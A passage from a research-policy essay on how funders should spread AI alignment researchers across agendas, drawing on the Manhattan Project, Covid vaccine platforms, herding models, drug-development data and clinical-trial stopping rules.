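A small group at the Los Alamos laboratory had been working on a backup design for the plutonium bomb, a harder one in which explosives crush the plutonium inwards. When the simpler design failed, the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the whole laboratory around the harder one in two weeks. It worked a year later. The small group had cost little compared with the rest of the project, but without it the laboratory would have had to start the harder design from nothing in July 1944.

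The Manhattan Project is evidence for keeping small teams on second-choice alignment agendas. In Nelson's example, the Air Force finishes one design and abandons the others, but methods for making AI safer may work better together, as the uranium plants did. Funders should therefore ask parallel teams to share results and make their tools compatible. The comparison is limited because the Manhattan Project is famous for succeeding, and people rarely study parallel programmes that wasted money. The project's leaders could also measure how enriched their uranium was, while alignment researchers often can't tell how close a method is to working.

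### Choosing vaccine platforms in 2020

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get Covid-19 vaccines as quickly as possible. It backed six main candidates, two on each of three platforms (general techniques for making a vaccine). One platform used messenger RNA (mRNA), another a harmless virus, and the third a protein. No regulator had ever approved an mRNA vaccine. The government also paid for manufacturing before trials had shown which vaccines worked, so that doses of any successful vaccine would be ready.

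US regulators authorised both mRNA vaccines in December 2020, one of the virus-based vaccines in February 2021 and one of the protein vaccines in July 2022. They never authorised the other two. If the government had backed only the protein platform and the timetable had stayed the same, it would have waited 19 months longer for its first vaccine.

Spreading candidates across platforms reduces the risk that they all fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each platform has a 60 percent chance of being suitable, and each candidate on a suitable platform has a 50 percent chance of working. With six candidates on one platform, the chance that at least one works is 59 percent. With two on each of three platforms, it is 83 percent. The same reasoning applies to a funder choosing six alignment pilots.

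The vaccine developers moved quickly mostly because of conditions that alignment lacks. They already had laboratories and staff, so they could start work as soon as they received government money. Large trials also showed within months which vaccines prevented disease. Alignment has no such test, so funders who run six agendas at the same time should plan from the start how they will compare the results.

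### When a year of research is worth most

Unlike vaccine developers, who knew the pandemic had already begun, alignment researchers don't know when their results will be needed. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes several ways timing affects the value of work. The longer people wait, the better they can see which problems matter and which tools will help, which favours doing specific research late. Work that corrects the field's course, makes people more skilled or brings in more of them is more valuable early, because its benefits accumulate. Some research also needs a long series of stages that each depend on the one before, which Ord calls serial depth. This is another reason to start early, though it is the one Ord was least certain about.

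Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, while building up the field was worth ten times as much. But the surveys available then gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, so Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years. With much less time, there is less to gain by waiting, and researchers who train for a decade may finish too late.

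Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made the case for preparing for early AI even if it is unlikely. If AI comes late, many people will have worked on safety by then, but only today's researchers can prepare for AI that comes soon. In the model, the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Doubling the work always adds the same amount, so one more year of work is worth less if the total will be large. The value of work aimed at early AI, divided by the value of work aimed at late AI, is the product of three ratios:

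1. how likely early AI is compared with late AI
2. how relevant today's work would be if AI came early, compared with if it came late
3. how much total work the late case will receive, compared with the early case

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with "soon" meaning within 20 years and "later" the 50 years after that. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the early case was therefore about three times as valuable, although early AI was less than a quarter as likely. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable. The estimates varied so widely that the first model's result ranges from 0.12 using the lowest to about 150 using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case was orders of magnitude more valuable than the other,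 and that people might be neglecting the early one.

The first model can also be used with newer numbers. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Suppose the early case is five years, the late case is fifteen, and the second ratio is still 1.5. If the field stays the same size, the late case receives three times as much work as the early one, and the product is 0.25 × 1.5 × 3, or about 1.1. If the field grows by 26 percent a year, as headcounts did between 2022 and 2025, the late case receives about 14 times as much work and the product rises to about 5. A funder who expects the field to grow quickly should therefore lean further towards work that helps soon.

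### Agendas for short and long timelines

Forecasts still disagree too much for anyone to plan around one date. Dario Amodei, whom the Forethought essay quotes, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Individual forecasts also cover a wide range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI soon, had a median of 2030 but gave a 10 percent chance to dates after 2050. Ord's own median was 2038.

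These forecasts imply a penalty for slow work. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a result ready in early 2029 a 72 percent chance of arriving before AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task, and a result ready in early 2037 a 24 percent chance. To compete with the faster project, the slower one would have to be three times as valuable if it arrived in time. Ord's figures, for AI capable of taking over the world if misaligned, are about 90 percent and a little over 50 percent, so the slower project could compete with less than twice the value of the faster one. Even Kokotajlo's forecast therefore doesn't rule out slow work.

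Short timelines favour AI control, evaluations, and interpretability aimed at present models. Anthropic's interpretability team has an 18-month horizon, which fits Amodei's expectations about timelines. Long timelines favour agent foundations, other theory, and training new researchers. They also favour methods that don't depend on the details of today's models, since the leading companies and technologies may change by 2035.

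Ord suspected that people already working on AI risk had gone beyond hedging against early AI and were betting on it, while governments and most academics were doing too little to prepare for it. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord accepted that work for short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but still recommended a balanced portfolio. Nobody has measured the current balance. The 2025 headcount, with far more people in evaluations than in agent foundations, is consistent with Ord's suspicion, though the low figure for theory may also reflect doubts about whether it works.

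Serial depth, or how much of the work must be done in sequence, affects which of these agendas can wait. Suppose a theory needs five successive stages of two years each, however many people work on it. If four people start at the end of 2026, they can finish in 2036. If funders wait until 2030 to see whether AI is coming slowly, the work can't finish until 2040, even with 40 people. Evaluations of particular models can't be run until those models exist, and a larger team can then run more of them at once. So a funder who gives significant weight to long timelines should start a small theory team now and leave some of the evaluation work for later. The theory team could spend ten years on the wrong problem, so it should choose its first stage partly to test whether the problem is the right one.

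## Keep researchers from crowding into the same agendas

A planner can work out a good split of researchers across agendas and still not achieve it, because researchers choose their own agendas and watch what others choose. An agenda is crowded when it has more people than the best split would give it. Herding can cause crowding, but so can easy training or demand from companies, and a remedy for one cause may not fix another.

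### How herding starts

In an *information cascade*, people treat others' decisions to join an agenda as evidence that it is good, until their own opinions no longer affect what they do. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). Suppose that agendas A and B look equally good but B is better, and that each researcher has a private hunch with a 70 percent chance of being right. They choose in turn. Each sees the earlier choices but not the hunches behind them, and follows their own hunch if the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose the first two researchers have the wrong hunch.

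| Researcher | Own hunch | Sees | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nobody | A |
| 2 | A | 1 person on A | A |
| 3 | B | 2 people on A | A |
| 4 | B | 3 people on A | A |
| 5 | B | 4 people on A | A |

The third researcher reasons correctly, since two hunches for A outweigh one for B. But that researcher would have chosen A with either hunch, so the fourth learns nothing from the choice and is in the same position as the third. All five end up working on A, even though three of them had hunches favoring B.

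With these numbers, the cascade settles on the wrong agenda about 16 percent of the time, no matter how many people join. If 25 researchers instead wrote down their hunches before seeing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only 2 percent of the time. But cascades are fragile. One public experiment favouring B, even one no more reliable than a single hunch, would be enough for the next researcher to follow their own hunch again.

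People also herd to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein assumed that able managers tend to see the same truth while poor ones see only noise, so a manager who fails alone looks incompetent rather than unlucky. A grantmaker might give an unusual agenda a 25 percent chance of success and a popular one 20 percent. If a success adds 10 points to the grantmaker's career, failing alone loses 2, and failing with others loses none, the popular agenda is worth 2 points (0.2 × 10) and the unusual one only 1 (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2). The grantmaker will fund the popular agenda until the unusual one's chance of success rises above a third.

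Training can keep an agenda crowded even when researchers don't copy each other's choices. If agenda A has eight mentors and agenda B has two, and each mentor takes the same number of fellows, four in five new fellows learn A's methods, and some of them become the next mentors. The ratio can last for years after people stop thinking it is right. Shared code has a similar effect, because fellows who start from existing tools are more likely to have results to show after three months.

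### Racing for credit and sharing results

Kitcher's prize-seekers chose between methods for solving one problem. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models scientists choosing between racing to solve a famous problem and continuing their ordinary work. Whoever solves the problem first takes the whole prize. In the paper's example, the prize is 20, each entrant pays 4 to enter, and three scientists have strengths of 10, 5 and 4, which determine how quickly each is likely to succeed. The most likely outcome is that the two strongest enter and the third stays out, because entering would give the third an expected loss of about 0.8.

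Whether two is the right number depends on how urgent the problem is. If time in the example is in years, the strongest scientist alone would need half a year on average, and the two together would need a third of a year. The second scientist's entry saves two months and costs 4, so it benefits society only if getting the solution a year sooner is worth more than 24. A third scientist would save less than another month, so a year would have to be worth more than 57 to justify their entry. Two scientists are therefore too many if a year is worth 10 and too few if it is worth 100. Alignment may have a deadline, so a race towards one agenda isn't necessarily wasteful.

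Bergstrom and colleagues also found that sharing partial results can slow a field down. When each stage earns its own credit, some scientists may leave after the easy stages, although they would have stayed if only the full solution earned credit.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) identifies a different danger in sharing results. It simulates scientists who repeatedly test whichever of two methods they think is better, then update their opinions based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with. Groups in which everyone saw all the results agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often. A few misleading results could turn everyone away from the better method, and then nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. After a 1954 study of more than 1,000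 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

Suppose agenda B works, but any one study of it has a 30 percent chance of a bad result. If three teams all drop B when the first study goes badly, they abandon a working agenda 30 percent of the time. That falls to 22 percent if each team finishes its own study before they compare results and follow the majority.

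Later work narrowed Zollman's result. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that it holds only when the problem is hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods that are nearly equally good. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) changed some of the model's assumptions and concluded that the effect of closer contact depends heavily on the context. Alignment is a small field with ambiguous results, so Zollman's result may hold there. That is still a poor reason for secrecy, which would also stop teams from finding each other's errors. Stubborn scientists also preserved diversity in Zollman's simulations, even when everyone saw all the results. A funder can get the same benefit by paying a team to stay with an agenda for two years while it shares all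 its results.

### Why drug companies avoid unfamiliar candidates

Funders and researchers also prefer work whose results are easy to judge, and the best measurements of the harm this does come from drug development. Suppose one drug candidate in five works, and developing each one costs $30 million. To break even, a company needs to expect at least $150 million in revenue from each success (30 / 0.2). If the candidates resemble earlier drugs, the company can use what it knows about those drugs to discard, say, half of the failures before development. One in three of the remaining candidates then works, so the company needs to expect only $90 million from each success.

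Developing the unfamiliar candidate would make similar ones easier to judge later. If that knowledge were worth $12 million and the company kept all of it, $90 million would be enough here too. If rivals got half the benefit, the company would need $120 million.

*Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off and compares the model with data on 17,630 drug candidates in the United States, of which 7,938 reached human trials and 1,379 won approval. Chemists score the similarity of two molecules from 0, for no shared substructures, to 1, for identical ones. A candidate's novelty is 1 minus its highest similarity to any drug that had entered human trials before it. A drug counts as a candidate's successor if the two score above 0.75, the drug began development after the candidate entered human trials, and the candidate is the earliest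 drug that similar to it. For example, Proellex, a fibroid treatment, had five successors even though safety concerns halted its trials. One of them, ulipristal acetate, is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

They compared drug candidates that entered trials at the same time for the same disease. A candidate one standard deviation more novel than another had 29 percent more successors on average, and those successors earned 32 percent more. Novel candidates were also more likely to fail, but failed drugs could still lead to valuable successors. Successors of unapproved drugs, including those still in development, earned over $16 billion a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for successors of approved drugs. An approved drug's successors earned more on average, but there were far more unapproved drugs.

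Companies were nevertheless less willing to develop novel candidates. Frankel and colleagues found that, for drugs in laboratory and animal testing, a one standard deviation increase in novelty was associated with a 5.7 percentage point lower chance of entering human trials, a drop of about 15 percent. Novel drugs that won approval earned about $108 million more a year, a premium of over 25 percent, which is consistent with companies having held them to a higher standard. That premium was twice as large where competition was above the median. Rivals collected about half of all revenue from successor drugs, which gives companies a reason to wait for someone else to develop a novel drug first.

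These are correlations, and Frankel and colleagues accept that they could have another explanation. Novel candidates may vary more, with more failures and more blockbusters, which would produce the same pattern even if companies treated every candidate alike. But this would not explain why the premium is larger in competitive areas, unless novel candidates also vary more there. The definition of a successor also favours novel drugs, because an imitative drug often loses the credit to the drug it imitated, but the result held when all similar predecessors shared the credit.

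If an alignment team tries an unfamiliar agenda and fails, the next team can judge similar ideas better, but the first team's members have to look for jobs with a failed project on their records. A company with a novel drug is in much the same position. However, drug companies have to register their trials and disclose their molecules in patents, so others learn from them anyway, whereas an alignment team can drop a project without telling anyone.

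### Many drugs for the same few targets

L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* reports that 37 drug targets, about 2 percent of the total, accounted for roughly a quarter of the drugs in development worldwide at the end of 2024. About 30 targets entered the pipeline for the first time that year, down from about 100 a year a decade earlier, even though the pipeline had nearly doubled in size. McKinsey, which like L.E.K. sells advice to drug companies, reports in *Charting the path to patients* that the share of the ten largest companies' pipelines devoted to targets with more than five drugs rose from 16 percent in 2000 to 68 percent in 2020.

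*Healthy Competition?*, a supplier's summary of an analysis in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, reports that 64 percent of proven drug targets had five or more companies pursuing them, while 54 percent of novel targets had only one. These figures don't show that the concentration was a mistake, because joining others on a proven target can be a good decision. Lovastatin, the first cholesterol-lowering statin to reach the market, led to several more, including Lipitor.

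That defence is weaker for TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells, because no drug targeting it had been shown to work. *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development* (Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman, 2026) counted 21 companies with 30 TIGIT drugs for cancer. Between May 2016 and September 2025, the companies enrolled nearly 49,000 patients in 220 trials, at an estimated cost of $3.1 billion to $3.6 billion. By November 2025, no regulator had approved any of the drugs, and companies had abandoned eight.

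Zhang and colleagues define herding as five or more companies competing on one target, whatever their reasons. Much of the rush into TIGIT drugs followed a single promising trial by Roche. *The ballad of TIGIT* describes how Gilead, Novartis and GSK then paid $175 million, $300 million and $625 million for shares in rival drugs within about a year. The companies could read Roche's results, so this was not a cascade in the strict sense, but any flaw in the trial would have misled them all.

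A hypothetical example shows why the last few drugs for an unproven target add so little. Suppose a target has a 10 percent chance of being sound, and a drug aimed at a sound target has a 50 percent chance of working. Each drug then has a 5 percent chance of working, close to the usual success rate for cancer drugs. Six drugs for this target give a 9.8 percent chance that at least one works, and 30 drugs give 10 percent. Thirty drugs with the same odds, each aimed at a different, independent target, would give 79 percent.

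An earlier rush into cancer drugs aimed at a growth-factor receptor called IGF-1R failed despite warning signs from animal studies. In *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023) followed 16 of these drugs. Companies and public bodies tested them in 183 trials with more than 12,000 patients, for over $1.6 billion, and none won approval for cancer. In half of 62 published animal results, the drug had slowed tumour growth by less than 50 percent. Many of those results came out after human trials had begun, so not every company could have known. Jentzsch and colleagues suggest herd instinct as one possible cause.

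In *Jia Jenny Liu on ‘Herding’ in Oncology Drug Development*, Liu, a cancer researcher, argues that herding can make investment less risky, speed up learning and bring trials to more patients. The benefit to patients has no real counterpart in alignment. Herding can still speed up learning there, because several teams with similar methods can check each other's results, but that takes a handful of teams rather than 21.

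### Did the amyloid hypothesis hold back Alzheimer's research?

Since 1991 the leading explanation of Alzheimer's disease has been that a protein called amyloid beta builds up in the brain and sets off the rest of the damage. The NIH spent about $1.6 billion on projects that mentioned amyloids in the fiscal year 2021 to 2022, roughly half of its Alzheimer's funding, according to Undark's *Why Alzheimer's Scientists Are Re-thinking the Amyloid Hypothesis* (2025). A project can mention amyloids without testing the hypothesis, so the hypothesis's share of the funding was probably no more than half.

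Critics say that supporters of the amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's used their influence over grants, journals and appointments to keep alternatives out. Kolstoe, a bioethicist at the University of Portsmouth, gives the less personal explanation that competitive funding goes to whoever best argues that their approach is the most promising, and that researchers become entrenched in the theory they started with. Many critics think amyloid matters but explains too little of the disease. Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?* (2022) describes the work of one of them, Ralph Nixon, who had spent decades in the field and was unimpressed by the modest effects of the anti-amyloid drug lecanemab.

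Results since then have not settled the matter. US regulators have approved drugs that remove amyloid. But a 2026 Cochrane review concluded that these drugs make no meaningful difference to people with early symptoms, according to *Amyloid isn’t Alzheimer’s*, a page by Food for the Brain, which campaigns against the amyloid hypothesis. Supporters can reply that treatment came too late, since the disease begins 15 to 25 years before symptoms. In a 2025 follow-up of people with inherited Alzheimer's, starting treatment before they had symptoms seemed to delay dementia, though all the participants knew they were receiving the drug.

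Even if amyloid was the wrong target, concentrating on it may have done little harm. Guth (2026) examined 567 Alzheimer's trials and found negative results for every kind of mechanism, including inflammation and metabolism. Guth blames how the field defines the disease, when it treats patients and how it measures success. If that is right, spreading the money more evenly would have led to failed trials across a wider range of mechanisms. But the neglected mechanisms may have failed because fewer people had worked on them and their drugs were worse.

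The concentration on amyloid is well documented, but nobody can show how much it delayed a treatment, if at all. A funder can see the risk without settling that question, because even if amyloid was the most likely explanation, the next grant might have done more good elsewhere, just as the fourth researcher in the opening example could add more to debate than to interpretability.

### Does interpretability have too many people?

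Interpretability is the natural test case in alignment because it was the largest agenda in the 2025 headcount. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed experts, who ranked the most detailed interpretability work well below work on validating and applying interpretability methods. The experts answered privately, so the low ranking suggests that the detailed work had more people than it merited, though very few of them rated that work.

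Even if the detailed work is crowded, researchers may not be imitating each other. They could each conclude independently that looking inside a model is the best way to catch deception that its behaviour doesn't reveal. The crowding could also arise because interpretability suits beginners, or because companies employ many of the researchers.

Each explanation leads to a different prediction. If training is the cause, interpretability's share should be larger among recent fellows than among people with five years' experience. If companies are the cause, its share should be larger inside them than outside. If people joined for good reasons, they should leave or change their methods when those reasons weaken. Anthropic's team did change its aims, though it stayed within interpretability. Imitation is the hardest to detect. A fellowship could test for it by asking applicants to rank agendas,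 showing a random half of them how many people work on each, and asking everyone to rank them again. If the applicants who saw the numbers moved towards the larger agendas more than the others did, headcount alone would be changing their minds. Nobody seems to have run such a test, and without one the claim that alignment researchers herd into interpretability remains a plausible guess.

Interpretability could also be crowded and still be the best place for the next researcher. In the earlier worked split, an agenda reached 63 percent of its potential with 50 people. If interpretability, with 122 people, and agent foundations, with 8, both followed that curve, the next person would add more to interpretability only if it were about ten times as likely as agent foundations to be the right approach. If reaching 63 percent takes 200 people instead, it would need to be only 1.8 times as likely.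 Anyone who calls interpretability overcrowded should therefore say how quickly they think its returns fall. They should also say which part they mean, because the search for a narrow signal of deception may succeed even if nobody ever reverse-engineers a whole model.

AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment, argued for work on neglected approaches because the dominant agendas may be local maxima, meaning they look better than anything similar but are worse than something nobody has tried. It proposed ten ideas, several drawn from neuroscience, and admitted that many might be ill-conceived. The argument is a reason to explore, but it isn't evidence that a particular neglected idea is good, and some ideas are neglected because people examined them and found them weak.

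### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking for private judgements before any discussion is the easiest remedy, and it prevents cascades. In the example with 70 percent hunches, the majority of five private opinions is about as reliable as a cascade of any length, and the majority of nine is right 90 percent of the time. Real advisers read the same papers, which makes their opinions less independent, so a funder would need more than nine, preferably from people with different backgrounds. This fits the earlier evidence from grant review, where discussion produced agreement only within each panel. Publishing reasons along with choices should also help, because the third researcher in the cascade would have been less misled if the first two had said they only slightly preferred A.

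Private judgements do little for a grantmaker who fears failing alone. If an organisation reserves part of its budget for agendas with few researchers, failures there are expected rather than seen as one person's mistake. The evidence for reserving money is indirect. *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2021) found that drug companies developed more novel candidates after an unexpected gain in wealth, which suggests that caution about money had been holding them back. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more inclined to explore new topics, although the institute may have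 picked people who would have done so anyway.

Money reserved for unpopular agendas has to last long enough for researchers to stay in them. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated academic careers with AI agents. After ten years, 41 percent of the agents that made distant moves into new topics were still active, compared with about 53 percent of those that stayed close to what they knew. Communities made up mostly of distant explorers began with more variety but lost it as the explorers dropped out. The greatest variety over ten years came from cautious explorers, which often changed topic but stayed near their expertise. The simulated percentages mean little for real careers, but it is believable that a field loses variety when its explorers drop out. A researcher with a two-year grant for an unpopular agenda may have to return to a popular one when the grant ends.

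A reserve also has a weakness, because applicants can relabel ordinary work as neglected. The funder should use a headcount to decide beforehand which agendas qualify, and leave the money unspent if nothing in them passes a basic quality test.

Having several independent funders helps people whose ideas most grantmakers dislike. If each of five funders has a 20 percent chance of backing an unusual but good proposal, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent if four of them copy the fifth. Bad proposals also benefit. If each funder has a 5 percent chance of accepting a bad proposal by mistake, it has a 23 percent chance of being funded. There is little direct evidence that having more funders leads to better choices, and five funders who rely on the same advisers may make much the same decisions. New money from AI company shareholders will bring more variety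 only if the donors hire grantmakers who disagree with the existing ones.

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for an exploratory grant scheme since 2013. Lotteries make sense where reviewers can reject bad proposals but can't rank good ones, which is roughly what the evidence on grant review shows. They can't help an idea that reviewers reject before the draw, and they reproduce whatever mix of proposals comes in. If 16 of 20 eligible proposals are about interpretability and the funder draws five, there is a 28 percent chance that all five winners will be about interpretability. Funders have learned mostly about whether lotteries are fair, what they cost and whether applicants accept them, and much less about whether they broaden the range of research. A funder who wants variety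 should hold the draw only among proposals on neglected agendas.

None of these remedies creates mentors, so an agenda that nobody can teach will stay small even if money is available. Funders can pay an experienced researcher to found a team and train others, which gives newcomers an alternative to the crowded agendas. AE Studio paid for its own start with consulting profits and planned prizes for other people's neglected ideas, but few founders have a business with about 150 staff to fund them. No study compares founder grants with other ways of spreading researchers across agendas. The case for founder grants rests on the shortage of mentors and is strongest where a funder already knows a capable person who would leave a crowded agenda if three colleagues could come too.

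## Set rules in advance for when to stop

A funder who pays a team to stay with an unpopular agenda also needs a way to end the work if it is going nowhere. A *stopping rule* is a condition, fixed before the work begins, under which a team ends an agenda or cuts it back. A complete rule has six parts:

1. A claim on which the agenda depends, such as that debate helps judges reach the truth on questions they can't settle alone.
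2. A milestone, meaning a result that the team should reach if the claim is true and probably wouldn't reach if it is false.
3. A date for the milestone.
4. A threshold, which is the lowest chance of success at which the work should continue.
5. A judge from outside the team, whom the funder names at the start.
6. The next-best use of the people, meaning what they would do if the agenda ended.

The threshold for stopping an agenda depends on the best alternative use of its researchers' time. A 10 percent chance of success is worth pursuing if they would otherwise work on something with a 5 percent chance, but not if they could work on something with a 20 percent chance. A funder who leaves out this comparison will end up asking whether the agenda has failed, and will rarely find a reason to stop because few research agendas fail outright.

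### How much a missed milestone should count

Suppose an agenda has a 30 percent chance of being workable, and the next-best use of its people is worth a 15 percent chance of an equally good result. A workable agenda would reach the milestone 70 percent of the time, and an unworkable one 20 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how to do the sum. Out of 1,000 such agendas:

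| | Workable | Unworkable | Share that are workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Reach the milestone | 210 | 140 | 60% |
| Miss the milestone | 90 | 560 | 14% |

A miss cuts the chance from 30 to 14 percent, just below what the people could achieve elsewhere, so the team should stop.

Now suppose that the milestone is easier, and an unworkable agenda would reach it half the time. Then 90 workable and 350 unworkable agendas would miss it. An agenda that misses still has a 20 percent chance of being workable, so the team should continue. If the team misses a second milestone of the same kind, that chance falls to 13 percent and the team should stop. This assumes that the two misses have separate causes. If the team missed both because it was short of computing power, the second miss adds little evidence that the agenda is unworkable.

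Whether a missed milestone justifies stopping therefore depends on how easily a bad agenda could have reached it. With these numbers, one miss is enough to stop only if an unworkable agenda would reach the milestone less than about 27 percent of the time. Teams that propose their own milestones have a reason to choose easy ones, such as publishing a paper or releasing a tool, which a competent team can do even if its idea is unsound. The funder should ask how often a team with a bad idea would reach the proposed milestone.

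In the first example, the rule raises the average chance of success only from 30 percent to 30.75, because the people who stop move from work with a 14 percent chance to work with a 15 percent chance. If their next-best option had a 25 percent chance, the rule would raise the average to about 37 percent. Strict rules are therefore most useful where people have good alternative work. The disruption of moving them could easily cancel a gain of one point.

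A rule that ends an agenda after any single miss is harsh when there are several milestones, because a workable agenda with a 70 percent chance of reaching each one has only a 34 percent chance of reaching three in a row. The judge should instead update the estimated probability that the agenda is workable after each milestone. Reaching the first milestone raises the estimate to 60 percent. Missing the second lowers it to 36 percent, and missing the third lowers it to 17 percent, which is still above the threshold for stopping. Under this approach, 70 percent of workable agendas survive all three reviews.

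### Futility rules in clinical trials

Drug developers have more detailed stopping rules than anyone in alignment. Under a futility rule, researchers end a trial early if the results so far make it unlikely to show a benefit.

In one common design for cancer drug trials, doctors treat a small first group and continue only if enough tumours shrink. Suppose a drug is worth developing if it shrinks tumours in 30 percent of patients, and not if it does so in only 10 percent. The doctors treat ten patients and stop if no more than one responds. They will stop 74 percent of the trials of poor drugs, but also 15 percent of the trials of good ones.

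In a larger trial, statisticians can calculate the chance that the final result will be positive, given the data so far. They often recommend stopping when that chance falls below 10 or 20 percent. The estimate depends heavily on what they assume about the remaining patients. Suppose a trial was large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit its developers expected, and halfway through, the observed benefit is a quarter of that. If the remaining patients benefit as little as the first half did, the chance of a positive result is about 4 percent. If they benefit as much as the developers expected, it is about 38 percent. Someone who wants to continue will prefer the second assumption, so the trial's designers should choose one before they see any data.

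The sponsor usually doesn't make this judgement alone. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) describes the boards of independent scientific, medical and statistical experts who review interim results and can stop a trial they consider unsafe or unethical. Boards can also recommend ending a trial because the drug seems unlikely to succeed. BioWorld (2025) reports that one panel did so for vilobelimab, a drug for a painful skin disease, after analysing the trial's first 30 patients, even though it had seen no harmful effects.

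An alignment funder can copy the independent board and the assumption fixed in advance. The probability calculations are harder to copy, because a clinical trial has many comparable patients, while an agenda may produce two or three results a year. A milestone made up of repeated tests, such as audits of ten models, is more like a trial than a single demonstration is.

### Why projects outlive their prospects

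Drug companies have good reasons to stop failing projects early, since late trials cost much more than early ones. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) describe "quick-kill" strategies, which aim to reduce late failures by deciding earlier whether to stop. Their paper, *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, is about the barriers to doing this, some of which other researchers have measured.

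One barrier to stopping is having nothing else to work on. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that listed companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. It compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which had revenues below $30 million and typically only one or two drugs in development.

| | Mature | Early-stage |
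|---|---|---|
| Candidates that entered phase 1 | 139 | 96 |
| Share that moved to phase 2 within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% |
| Phase 2 patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% |
| Share of those moved to phase 2 that reached phase 3 within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% |
| Share of those moved to phase 2 that won approval | 28.6% | 8.5% |

Early-stage companies with plenty of cash were the most likely to go ahead, moving about three-quarters of their candidates into phase 2. Only one of those 31 candidates reached phase 3. Early-stage companies with less cash were only slightly more likely than mature ones to go ahead, presumably because outside investors would have had to agree.

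Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple model. A company should begin phase 2 if the chance of success times the payoff, minus the cost of the trial, is at least what the drug would be worth if dropped. Managers with only one drug also gain personally by continuing, such as by keeping their jobs or using their specialised knowledge. Suppose the payoff is 100, the trial costs 12 and the dropped drug is worth 5. The company should continue only if the chance of success is at least 17 percent. If continuing is worth an extra 4 to the managers, they will go ahead at 13 percent.

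Early-stage companies do not seem to have been taking bigger risks for bigger prizes, since their candidates were no more novel on average and the few drugs they launched earned less than those of mature companies. But reluctance to stop can't explain all the results. Only 8 percent of all the early-stage companies' candidates moved through both steps to phase 3 on this timetable, compared with 16 percent of the mature companies'. With equally good drugs and the same ability to pay for phase 3, the early-stage companies should have gotten at least as large a share through, because they were less selective. Weaker candidates, less experience or less money must account for part of the gap.

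A small alignment group that exists to pursue one idea is in a similar position to a company with one drug. A funder can make stopping easier on the group's members by promising, in the original grant, to pay them for six months after the agenda ends while they find other work.

Risk aversion can also delay the decision to stop a project. Moren Lévesque, Annapoornima Subramanian and Vareska van de Vrande studied about 1,300 early-stage drug discovery projects. According to York University, where Lévesque teaches, they found that highly risk-averse companies took longer to end projects on first-of-their-kind drugs. The researchers recommend being most patient with drugs that have a moderate number of competitors, but warn that drugs for rare diseases could disappear under that advice unless governments step in.

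People also tend to continue a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which is called *escalation of commitment*. In a 1976 laboratory study, Barry Staw asked people to invest in hypothetical research projects. They stuck more firmly to projects they had chosen themselves and to projects that had gone badly.

*Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) looked for the same behaviour in 11,228 drug projects that US companies began between 1985 and 2019. Each project had completed a phase 1 or phase 2 trial that met its goals. The trials finished nearly a year late on average, and companies later dropped 31 percent of the projects. Companies were 4.4 percentage points less likely to drop a project when its delay was one standard deviation longer. A past delay should not be a reason to continue a project, and it shortens the time left on the patent.

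To test whether companies tolerate long delays only on projects they already believe in, Guenzel and Liu looked at delays that arose because the hospitals running a trial had become crowded with other trials. These delays had a similar effect. Delay was also unrelated to independent estimates of a drug's chance of approval, the number of doses tested and expected sales. The effect was about twice as strong when the chief executive at the start of the trial was still in charge at the end. Chief executives whose wealth depended more on the share price also stuck more firmly to delayed projects.

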